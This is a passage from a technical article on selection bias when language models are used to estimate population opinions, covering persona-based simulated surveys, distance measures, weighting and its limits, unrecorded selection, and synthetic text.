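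Combinations of familiar tags have the same problem. Suppose that in one language 30% of younger and 70% of older adults say yes, while in a second language 60% of younger adults say yes and no older adult wrote anything. The user asks for the second language and "older adult". The model would predict 60% if it ignored the age tag in that language, 100% if it added the same 40-point difference as in the first language, and 89% if it multiplied the odds of a yes by the same factor. All three rules fit every document in the corpus, and the user can't tell from the output which one the model has learned.

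As with weights, the more characteristics a user combines, the more likely that no writer in the corpus had them all. A developer can count the documents and authors with each combination of tags and publish the counts with the model, so users can see which combinations appear in the corpus.

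## Describing the population in the prompt

Few developers tag documents with anything about their authors, and most users receive a finished model that they can't retrain. They can still describe the target population in the prompt. A persona prompt tells the model which kind of person to answer as, and a simulated survey built on such prompts has four steps:

1. Divide the target population into groups and look up each group's share, for example in a census.
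2. Write a persona prompt for each group, such as "You are a 70-year-old woman living in a small town."
3. Ask the question under each prompt many times and work out the percentage for each answer.
4. Average the percentages, weighting each group by its share.

The last step is the same post-stratification as with a tagged model, but a persona is a weaker condition than a tag. Training tied the tag "older adult" to 50 particular documents, whereas the effect of a sentence about being 70 years old depends on whatever the model associates with it, including what outsiders write about older adults.

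### Early results and objections

Argyle and colleagues (2023) had the first well-known success with the method and named it "silicon sampling". *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts that they gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories, and its answers reproduced the distributions of opinion in the American National Election Study, an academic survey of US voters.

Objections soon followed. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models with opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a page of research notes, Santurkar and colleagues found that every human subgroup was more representative than any of the models and that training on human feedback made the match worse. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) also cites them as finding weak steerability, meaning that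 naming a group in the prompt did little to move the models' answers towards that group's.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) showed that models' answers to multiple-choice questions depend on the order and labels of the options. Suppose a model would answer "yes" 32% of the time without an order effect, but whichever option comes first gains 10 points. The model will answer "yes" 42% of the time when "yes" comes first and 22% when "no" does. Averaging the two orders gives 32%, but only because the gain is the same in each. A researcher who tried only one order might report an estimate that is 10 points off as the population's opinion.

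According to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026), Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that a model's average answers can look close to those of real respondents while the spread of answers and the relationships between variables differ.

### Total variation distance

To compare such results, researchers need a measure of how far a simulated distribution lies from a real one. A common choice is the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the differences between the two distributions:

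TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|,

where H(i) is the share of people who choose answer i and M(i) is the model's share. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", and the model gives 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 20, 20, 0 and 0 points, so the TVD is 0.20. In other words, 20 of every 100 simulated answers would have to change to match the people. The TVD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

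TVD ignores the order of the answers. If the model had moved the same 20 points from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", the TVD would still be 0.20. The Wasserstein distance also counts how many places each answer has to move, so it would rise from 0.20 to 0.60.

### Choosing a base or a post-trained model

The early studies disagreed partly because they used different kinds of models and asked them for different things. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, in which the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher counts the answers, from estimation, in which the model states the percentages directly.

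They tested both on 59 questions about economic issues, each with four possible answers, from a Pew survey of September 2019. They asked the questions under seven conditions. One described nobody in particular, and the others described a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant and someone with an upper-level income. The six models, three base models and their post-trained versions, had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

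For emulation, the researchers collected 100 free-text answers per question without showing the options, so option order could not affect the answers. They gave a base model the beginning of an interview in which the participant had already mentioned, for example, being a Democrat. They told a post-trained model to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the four options. The table gives the average TVD from the real answers over the seven conditions.

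| Model pair | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Guess of 25% for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base models were better than the post-trained models at answering as individuals in every pair and every condition. The post-trained models did worse than the 25% guess in all 21 comparisons. But the base models' advantage over the guess was small. They beat it in 11 of the 21 comparisons on TVD and in 20 on the Wasserstein distance. This suggests that they usually put their answers near the right place on the scale but didn't get the exact shares.

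Those 11 successes were spread unevenly across groups. All three base models beat the guess for Democrats and very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The base models' errors were only slightly larger for the conservative groups. The results differed mainly because the liberal groups' human answers were further from an even split, which made the guess easier to beat.

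Chance accounts for part of the error in the individual answers. About a fifth of the base models' answers were unusable, and with about 80 answers to four options, even a perfect simulator would have a TVD of about 0.07. The matching step adds more error, since the judging model agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of 200 answers. Neither source of error affects the stated percentages, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable.

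Post-training also changed how different the groups appeared. The researchers computed the TVD between each of the 15 pairs of groups, for people and for the models. Compared with the human differences, those in the base models were about 70% as large, and those in the post-trained models were roughly twice as large. The base models also ranked the pairs more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

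In the running example, 70% of older and 30% of younger adults would say yes, a difference of 40 points. A model that shrinks the difference to 28 points might give 64% and 36%, and one that doubles it might give 90% and 10%. When each group is half of the population, both models get the overall share right at 50%, because the errors cancel. If older adults were a fifth of the population, the true share saying yes would be 38%, but the first model would give 42% and the second 26%.

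Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training builds a single assistant character, so a prompt for a Democrat produces the assistant's impression of one. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less varied. Even with more random sampling, pairs of answers from the post-trained models overlapped 8 to 14 times as much in their two-word sequences as pairs from the base models.

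Other work also finds exaggerated differences between groups. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a benchmark based on two large surveys in which models overstated how well identity predicts real respondents' attitudes.

The experiment doesn't settle the choice for every case. The survey is from 2019 and the models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so opinion may have changed in between. All the questions concern economics, where US opinion follows party lines. Each persona had a single attribute, so the experiment didn't test combinations such as a young Protestant Republican. Developers also rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so users of those models usually have only the post-trained version.

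### Asking for answers or for percentages

If someone wants only the percentages for one question, asking for them directly is probably best. Two of the three base models came closer to the real figures that way than by answering as individuals, and the post-trained models did in all three cases. Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated percentages, had the lowest error. Its TVD was 0.142, which means about 14 of every 100 answers were still under the wrong option.

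A model that states an accurate percentage may have learned it from news reports of Pew's results, just as it may have learned the average pension from official tables. If so, its accuracy on old survey questions is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a question no pollster has asked. A base model that imitates people doesn't need to have seen the poll, but its answers reflect all the distortions in who wrote the corpus.

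According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at Prolific, an online survey platform, surveyed 996 people in the United States about politics and consumer topics. They then tried to reproduce the results with simulated respondents. Giving the model a demographic persona for each participant produced roughly three times the error of asking it once for the overall distribution without information about any participant. The personas tended to give the stereotypical answer for their group.

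Asking each persona for a probability distribution instead of a single answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. If that cut applies to the tripled error, it would still be 1.6 to 2 times that of the single request. Prolific recruits human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fall short, but its result agrees with the table above, in which post-trained models were poor at answering as individuals and better at estimating distributions.

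Gordon also reported that the method worst at reproducing the distribution was among the best at naming the most popular answer. If people split 55% to 45% and the simulation gives 95% to 5%, it names the right answer but its TVD is 0.40. Scoring only the most popular answer therefore favours methods that exaggerate the majority.

Researchers interested in how opinions go together might turn to simulated respondents, because stated percentages for two questions don't show whether the same people said yes to both. The evidence for simulated respondents is poor here as well. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, on 52 questions about attitudes. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked than people's, so knowing a few of a persona's opinions made the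 rest easier to predict.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated respondents' complete sets of answers cover the range found among real respondents. No model reached human level on either of two surveys. In the main tests, every model did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the question's overall percentages, ignoring connections between questions. Testing one question at a time would not have revealed this failure.

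### Short labels and life stories

The persona can be one label, a list of attributes or several pages of life story. Longer descriptions aren't reliably better. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two open chat models personas with several attributes, taken from the records of US participants in the World Values Survey. Over more than 70,000 answers, the personas didn't clearly improve the overall match with the survey and often made it worse. They also moved errors from some subgroups to others, which a single average would hide.

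Adding detail to a persona can make the output less varied. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues found that the range of a model's representations narrowed systematically as persona descriptions became more detailed, possibly because each detail moves the model towards a familiar type of character. If a user adds "retired teacher" and "keen gardener" to every older persona, the simulated answers will vary less than those of older adults in general.

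Detail from real people seems to help. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports that agents built from two-hour interviews reached 85% normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey. Normalised accuracy is the share of people's answers that the agents match, divided by the share that people repeat when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% scores 85%.

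*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* calls such interviews rich but expensive. Anyone who can conduct two-hour interviews with a good sample of the population could also ask them the question directly. In Gordon and colleagues' study, adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variation that the personas had caused, but the error was still larger than with the single request for a distribution.

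*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own tests. It attributes the benefit of personas that represent the population to the evidence about behaviour they contain, not to the length of the prompt. The first-person life stories in Kang and colleagues' study seem to be an exception, because they helped even though language models wrote them, but that test used base models.

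A first-person life story is worth trying with a base model, but a short label with a request for percentages is a better starting point for a post-trained model. A user who wants to add more should use facts about actual members of the group.

### The persona set as a sample

A set of personas is itself a sample, and whoever writes the personas decides who is in it. Copying the attributes of real survey participants carries over that survey's gaps. Drawing attributes from official tables requires a table for every combination of attributes, as weighting on several characteristics does. If a language model makes up the people, the model's defaults determine who is included, so the personas again reflect the corpus population.

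Li, Chen and colleagues examined these practices in a 2025 position paper, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. In simulations of US presidential elections and general opinion surveys, personas generated by ad hoc methods produced biased results that differed substantially from the real outcomes. They call for a proper science of persona generation and have published about a million personas for others to study. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that the way a model is asked for personas can also substantially change how they portray people.

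How well a persona set matches a population depends on which official figures it is checked against. Song and Hong examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictitious adults that Nvidia released in April 2026. They sorted the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province and computed the total variation distance (TVD) from each of several official counts. The share of any subgroup made up of these cells can be off by at most the TVD.

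| Official count used for comparison | Largest possible error in a subgroup's share |
|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 1.81 points |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.75 points |
| Census, Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.56 points |
| Census, everyone living in Korea, November 2024 | 1.42 points |

Song and Hong equate the first figure with the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people, and the third with that of a survey of about 30,000. The personas are the same in every row, but the registered population changed by 1.60 points on this measure between January 2025 and April 2026, partly because it aged. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the personas, which matched the register in January 2025 but was 1.1 points too low by April 2026.

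Nvidia doesn't say in its description of the data which official tables it used or from which date. Song and Hong found that the census of Korean nationals was the closest match among the counts they tried, but they don't claim it was the source. A user who wants to describe everyone living in Korea this year should compare the personas with a count of those people, even if the personas match another count more closely.

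Small mismatches like this are easy to correct. All 204 cells contained personas, so Song and Hong could post-stratify the whole set. The weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, and the weighted set matched the April 2026 register exactly.

Reweighting cannot add a group that is missing from the persona set. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) compared answers from the same Nvidia personas, who are all at least 19 years old, with a Korean survey that has an age group of 10 to 19. The 19-year-old personas therefore stood in for that whole group, but their answers were much closer to those of real 19-year-olds than to those of the group. A user can find such a gap by checking the personas' ages before running anything.

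### Right shares, wrong answers

Matching the personas to the population corrects only who takes part. Suppose, in the running example, a user creates 400 personas of older adults and 600 of younger ones. The model answers yes for 90% of the older personas and 20% of the younger ones, but the true figures are 70% and 30%. The simulated survey gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

The census shows that each group is half of the population, so the user corrects the weights and gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. The true figure is 50%, so correcting the weights has increased the error from 2 points to 5.

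The error of a simulated survey has two parts. Let p_g be group g's share of the personas, s_g its share of the population, m_g the model's percentage for the group and t_g the true percentage. Then

error = Σ (p_g − s_g) m_g + Σ s_g (m_g − t_g).

The first sum comes from the composition of the persona set and the second from the answers. In the example they are −7 and +5 points, so they partly cancelled until the user removed the first. Post-stratification always reduces the first sum to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Adding personas doesn't change the second sum either, because a million of them would give the same 90% and 20%.

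Song and Hong state the same limitation for their measure. The 1.81 points they report would also cap the error in a survey result if the personas in each cell answered like the real people in it, but they didn't test that assumption. So demographic alignment is necessary for valid answers but not sufficient.

Gordon and colleagues encountered the second sum in practice. They processed their simulated respondents with multilevel regression and post-stratification, a standard technique in opinion research that makes estimates for small groups more stable by using data from similar groups, then weights the estimates. Kim reports that they used the same procedure on their human sample, and that the remaining error did not change. None of their methods matched the accuracy of a second human sample.

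A user can't estimate the second sum by writing more or better-matched personas, because that sum contains the true percentages t_g, which the user can get only from the answers of real members of each group.

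## Selection that the metadata does not record

Weights, tags and persona prompts all sort people by traits that somebody has recorded, such as age. They can correct for older adults writing less than younger ones, but not for differences between older adults who write and older adults who don't. Weights and tags therefore rest on an assumption that statisticians call ignorability: among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone's text reached the corpus is unrelated to what it says. In symbols,

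P(text | traits, S = 1) = P(text | traits),

where S = 1 again marks a text that survived every step from the writer to the corpus.

The running example has met this condition so far, because older adults who wrote said yes as often as older adults in general. Now suppose that 70% of all older adults would say yes, but only 50% of those who publish do. Their 50 documents then contain 25 yes answers instead of 35, and the whole corpus contains 310 yes answers, or 31%. Giving each age group half the weight moves the estimate to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%. The true figure is still 50%, so weighting on age removes nine of the 19 points of error. A tagged model has the same problem, because it answers yes only 50% of the time when the user supplies the tag "older adult".

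It would be better to give each older adult's yes a weight of 14 and each no a weight of 6, because an older adult who would say no is 2.33 times as likely to publish as one who would say yes. But calculating these weights requires the 70% figure that the researcher is trying to find.

The usual warning signs don't appear either. Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is still 190, although a ten-point error is typical of a random sample of 25 people.

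### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for such errors. Let R be 1 for each member of the population whose answer somebody recorded and 0 for everyone else, let G be the person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and let f be the recorded fraction of the population. The average recorded answer is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

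error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. This is pure algebra and holds however people came to be recorded, provided that the recorded answers are true.

In a population of 10 million where half would say yes, σ is 0.5. If a dataset contains answers from 100,000 of them, f is 0.01 and the square root is 9.95. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of the same size, so the 100,000 answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. A researcher who treated them as a random sample would report 52.5%, with a margin of error of 0.3 points.

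Here, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of the people who would say yes are in the data, compared with 0.95% of those who would say no. Hardly anyone would notice this difference. But the correlation is less negligible than it sounds, because it can't exceed about 0.1 when the data include so small a fraction of people.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the population were a billion and the data still covered 1% of it, there would be 10 million answers, but with the same correlation they would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The ratio of the error to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations. The ratio is 16 for the population of 10 million and 158 for the population of a billion.

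Weighting reduces the correlation, but it also reduces the effective sample size. Meng's version of the formula for weighted data replaces the number of answers with Kish's effective size. Suppose the target in the running example has 2 million adults. Weighting on age then shrinks the correlation by more than three quarters, from −0.0085 to −0.0020. But the effective size falls from 1,000 to 190, which raises the square root in the formula from 45 to 103, so the error falls only from 19 points to 10.

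Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because R is 1 for every person in them. Elections are a rare case in which the true figure is known later. Meng used the 2016 US presidential election to calculate a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large academic survey, so they were slightly less likely than others to be in it. The same survey in 2024 had 60,000 participants. Its organisers drew random adults from census data and matched each to the most similar member of an online panel, based on traits such as gender and race. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found that the correlation was still −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. The state samples had between 85 and 4,222 participants, but they predicted Trump's share only about as well as random samples of 12 to 22 people. Those figures include participants who may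 not have voted, but the typical error was still 12 points among people the organisers had confirmed as voters.

### Surveys that stayed wrong after weighting

Official records of how many people had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine provided another check. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared these records with three weighted online surveys of US adults.

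| Survey | Responses each time | Main traits in the weights | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Age, sex, state, race, education, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and others | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than a random sample of ten people would be expected to.

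Part of its error came from a recorded trait, education. People with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in March but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse survey, weighting raised the same group from 14% of the sample to the correct 39%, but the survey's vaccination estimate was still far too high two months later. If the survey recorded vaccinations correctly, the people who answered must have been more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same age, race and education who didn't answer.

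Bradley and colleagues suggest two traits that might explain this. Partisanship is related to both vaccination and answering surveys, and neither large survey asked about it. People in rural areas were less likely to be vaccinated, and neither survey's weights accounted for where in a state people lived.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weights. When the researchers reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did, its error rose by one point, which left the estimate 2 points too high. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave internet access to people who had none, but only 21 participants in that round came from this offline group, and dropping them moved the estimate by half a point. Two of three other small or medium-sized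 surveys also missed the official figure, so small surveys aren't automatically better.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 participants overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while one with 2,700 participants overestimated it by 14.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the US study, objects that the correlation leaves out errors other than sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues calculate it from the total error, so it does include errors from badly worded questions, though it is then no longer strictly a correlation. They also found that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. However, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states agreed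 much better with official figures in May (rank correlation 0.78) than in March (0.31), even though its national estimate had worsened. So data that give a badly wrong level can still give a usable comparison, as the objection implies, but a user can't tell in which months they do.

### Weighting Twitter users by estimated traits

Twitter is a closer parallel to a training corpus. Standard weights often worsened the county predictions of Giorgi and colleagues, by an amount that depended on the traits used. Without weights, the correlation between predicted and actual county statistics averaged 0.640 across their four health measures.

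| Trait in the weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Age | 0.487 |

Weighting by combinations of traits gave worse results than no weighting for all three combinations tested, under both standard methods, with correlations from 0.473 to 0.627.

Weighting on age did the most harm, although the users differed most from the population in age. The average county median age was 22 when estimated from tweets and 39 in the census. The age weights had both problems described earlier, sparse groups and estimates that vary too little. After the researchers corrected these problems, the average correlation rose to 0.677 using weights on income alone.

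This is evidence about noisy labels and groups with little data more than about unrecorded selection. The researchers trained their model on actual statistics from other counties, so it can compensate for any bias that is the same everywhere. A percentage read directly from a predictor is not corrected in this way.

### When recorded traits are enough

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and includes selection as one of the effects. It proves that, without further assumptions, selected data determine the true distribution of an outcome among people with given traits if and only if selection is independent of the outcome among people with those traits. This is the ignorability assumption again, and because it is necessary, a better method cannot remove the need for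 it without assuming something else.

In the running example, the condition holds if age affects both what people think and whether they publish, and nothing else connects the two. It fails if the answer itself affects whether someone publishes. Two different worlds would then leave exactly the same documents:

- In one, half of all older adults would say yes, and everyone is equally likely to publish.
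- In the other, 70% would say yes, and those who would say no are 2.33 times as likely to publish.

Older adults publish as many yes answers as no answers in either case, so even a trillion such documents would give a model no basis for choosing between the two worlds.

Data from outside the corpus can help if they record the right trait. Suppose that older adults' income explains the gap. Of all older adults, 80% have low incomes, and 80% of these would say yes. The other 20% are well off, and 30% of them would say yes, which gives 70% overall. Well-off people publish more, so they wrote 30 of the 50 documents, with nine yes answers, and the others wrote 20, with 16. That is 25 of 50, as before. If selection is unrelated to the answer within each income group, the researcher can calculate

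0.8 × (16/20) + 0.2 × (9/30) = 0.64 + 0.06 = 70%,

and the estimate for the whole target returns to 50%. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this general form of post-stratification. It requires the income of every writer in the corpus and, from a source without selection, the incomes of older adults in general.

If people who would say no are more likely to publish than people who would say yes, by the same factor at every age, the corpus gives the wrong share of yes answers for both age groups but the right odds ratio between them. The odds of a yes are 1 to 1 in the older adults' documents and 3 to 7 in the younger adults', so under that assumption a researcher could report that older adults' odds are 2.33 times as high. In the example, though, the factor is 2.33 for older adults and 1 for younger adults, so the true odds ratio is 5.4.

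### Labels that make the estimate worse

Recording another trait might capture the missing cause, but it can also create a link between selection and the answer where there was none. Suppose that half of 400 older adults have spare time and half are unhappy with their pension. The two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations contains 100 people. The unhappy people would all say yes and the others no, so the true share of yes answers is 50%. Of the people with spare time, 30% publish, compared with 10% of those without it.

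The corpus then has 80 documents, 40 of them with a yes. The estimate is correct without any weights.

Now suppose that people join a pensioners' club if they have spare time, are unhappy with their pension, or both. The club has 300 members, and a researcher who knows this weights on membership. Members wrote 70 of the documents, of which 40 (57%) contained a yes. Non-members wrote the other ten, which all contained a no. The weighted estimate is 0.75 × 57% + 0.25 × 0% = 43%, which is seven points too low.

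The error arises because 67% of all members would say yes, but most members who publish have spare time, and many of them joined for that reason alone. Statisticians call a trait like membership a collider, because arrows from two causes meet at it in a causal diagram. Comparing people with the same value of a collider makes its causes correlated, as selection did in McMilin's simulation. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' diagrams, a set of two traits is enough to recover the truth, but a different set of three is not.

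A researcher has to decide which traits to use based on some idea of what causes what, which can't be obtained from the corpus. Age can't be a collider, because nothing that people do or think changes it. Memberships, followed accounts and the site where someone posts are riskier. They can still be worth recording, since the same membership might be the main reason some people publish and think as they do.

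### Why text goes missing

Surveys lose people who don't answer. Text has further causes of selection, several of which depend directly on what a person would say.

| Cause | Whose text is missing | Evidence that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to publish | People with mild opinions or little interest in being heard | A survey that also asks people whether they post |
| Fear | People whose opinion could cost them a job, a friendship or their freedom | Anonymous surveys |
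| Moderation | People whose posts break a site's rules, or seem to | The site's own records of removed posts |
| Deletion | People who changed their mind or came to regret a post | Two crawls of the same pages at different dates |

A label such as "older adult" records none of these kinds of selection. Deletion is the easiest to measure. Suppose a crawler collects 1,000 posts in the week they appear, and 500 contain a yes answer. A year later, 100 of the posts have been deleted, including 60 with a yes answer. Of the remaining 900, 48.9% contain a yes answer, so deletion has lowered the estimate by about one point. This method misses posts that users deleted before the first crawl.

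Moderation can be harder to correct for than reluctance to post. If a site removes every post that expresses some opinion, overlap fails, and no weight can restore the opinion. If it removes half of them, doubling the weight on the rest would be enough, as long as the researcher knows the removal rate and the surviving posts resemble the removed ones.

Fear can also change what people write. Chooi mentions the "shy Trump supporter" explanation for the polling errors, that some voters didn't want to admit their choice to a pollster. Someone who fears the consequences of a post may likewise publish the opposite of what they think. Meng's formula doesn't apply as it stands when the recorded answers are false. A predictor could then match what people write and still be wrong about their opinions.

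Other steps, including the language filters discussed earlier, select mainly on who the writer is. Giorgi and colleagues note that selecting posts with location data favours certain ages and genders. Weights on recorded traits can in principle correct for this kind of selection.

### How different the silent would have to be

A researcher who can't rule out unrecorded selection can still work out how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. In the running example, the weighted estimate of 40% suggests that most people would say no. Let k be how many times as likely people who would say no are to end up in the corpus as people of the same age who would say yes. If a share s of a group's documents say yes, the true share in the group is

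ks / (ks + 1 − s).

For older adults, s is 50%, and k = 2.33 recovers the true 70%. The next table shows how the estimate for the whole target population depends on k.

| k | Older adults | Younger adults | Everyone, if k applies to both groups | Everyone, if k applies only to older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| 1 (ignorability) | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 35% | 45% | 43% |
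| 1.5 | 60% | 39% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 67% | 46% | 56% | 48% |
| 2.33 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The conclusion that most people would say no therefore holds unless k is above about 1.53 in both groups, or above 2.33 among older adults alone. If only 15% of the documents in each group had contained a yes answer, the tipping point would be 5.7 and the conclusion would be much safer. A researcher can report the tipping point next to the estimate so that readers can judge whether selection that strong is plausible. Allowing any value of k would give the worst-case bounds again, which are very wide when most people are silent. Chooi cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which allowing for any opinion among people who don't respond raises a poll's error from the reported 3% or so to about 49%.

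Past errors give a rough idea of which values of k are realistic. If the true vaccination rate was 60%, the overestimates in the US surveys correspond to ratios, even after weighting, of about 2.2 for Facebook, 1.9 for Household Pulse and 1.2 for Axios–Ipsos. This time the ratios favour the vaccinated, who would say yes. By that standard, a tipping point of 1.53 is low, so the conclusion that most people would say no is fragile.

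Meng proposes using correlations from earlier elections in this way. Chooi went further, using the average correlation from 2016 to estimate the error in the 2024 poll and then subtracting it. With a correlation of −0.0045, a sample of 2,503 from about 7 million voters in Pennsylvania would get a correction of about 12 points in Trump's favour. Across the states, the method lowered the typical error from 13 points to 5. It worked because the two elections had similar correlations, and Chooi warns that future elections may not.

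A researcher could take k from a question whose true answer is known, such as one in a recent survey, and apply it to a question nobody has asked. But the correlation is specific to a question and a time. Bradley and colleagues point out that it could rise during the vaccination campaign even if people's willingness to answer surveys stayed the same, because vaccination came to depend less on eligibility and more on personal choice. Germany had a similar shift. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys there with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59. The eight that began by June 2021 had a median error of 2.6 points, mostly too low. The median for all 34 was 9.8 points, and most of the significant errors were overestimates. Correcting the later surveys with k from the early ones would have made their estimates worse.

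A borrowed k is most credible when the known and unknown questions concern the same people, period and subject. Even then it is a guess about people who wrote nothing, and measuring it would require answers from a random sample of them.

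## Filling gaps with model-generated text

Surveying people who wrote nothing is slow and expensive, but a language model can write thousands of documents in their place, called synthetic text, for very little money. In the running example, a developer could have a model write 900 documents in the voice of older adults and add them to the 50 real ones. Each age group would then have 950 documents, so the developer would not need weights.

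Suppose the generator, the model that writes the new text, learned from the same corpus and reproduces the mix of answers in the 50 documents. About 70% of the new documents will contain a yes, and the estimate for the target will be 50%, the same as with weights. The precision won't improve either. With only the 50 real documents, the share containing a yes among older adults has a standard error of 6.5 points. Treating all 950 documents as real would give 1.5 points, but the correct figure is 6.6, because the new documents reproduce any chance error in the 50 real ones.

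Now suppose the developer's prompt uses the word "pensioner" and the generator reproduces the outsiders' version from the earlier example, in which 90% say yes. Then 845 of the 950 documents labeled "older adult" (89%) contain a yes, and the estimate for the target is 59.5%.

### What a generator can add

Information theory expresses the limit as the data processing inequality. Let X be the target population, D the corpus and Z the text that the generator writes. If D is the generator's only source, then

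I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to synthetic data and adds that random variation in the generator's output doesn't raise the limit. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for estimation and warns that users need to know how many real cases lie behind a synthetic sample. For the 950 documents, that number is 50.

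A generator also passes on the gaps in its own training data. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025), the speech models were trained on Bible recordings made only by men, so all the synthetic voices were male.

The usual reply is that D is seldom the only source. A large generator may have learned from other languages, census tables and newspapers that a smaller model's corpus lacks, and it can include that knowledge in the text it writes. Fluent text can also teach grammar even if it contains no new facts about the speakers. The inequality limits the information in the text but not how much of it a model learns in one training run, so rewriting a document might make its content easier to learn. For each method, it therefore matters what information about the target enters and from where.

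| Method | What can enter about the target | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Vocabulary and grammar | The translation system, while the opinions come from writers in the source language |
| Rewriting | What some members wrote | Their documents, minus whatever the generator drops |
| Personas | The shares of ages, incomes or illnesses | Official statistics, while the generator supplies the opinions |
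| Interviews and archives | Members' own words | People who agreed to talk, or whose papers survived |

### Translating into a scarce language

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages. Most of it comes from a pipeline that translates text, checks it and repairs errors.

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web pages into 36 languages. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native text, meaning text that people wrote in the language. On average over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text matched the native models' final benchmark score after 28 billion tokens, and their own final score was about 15% higher.

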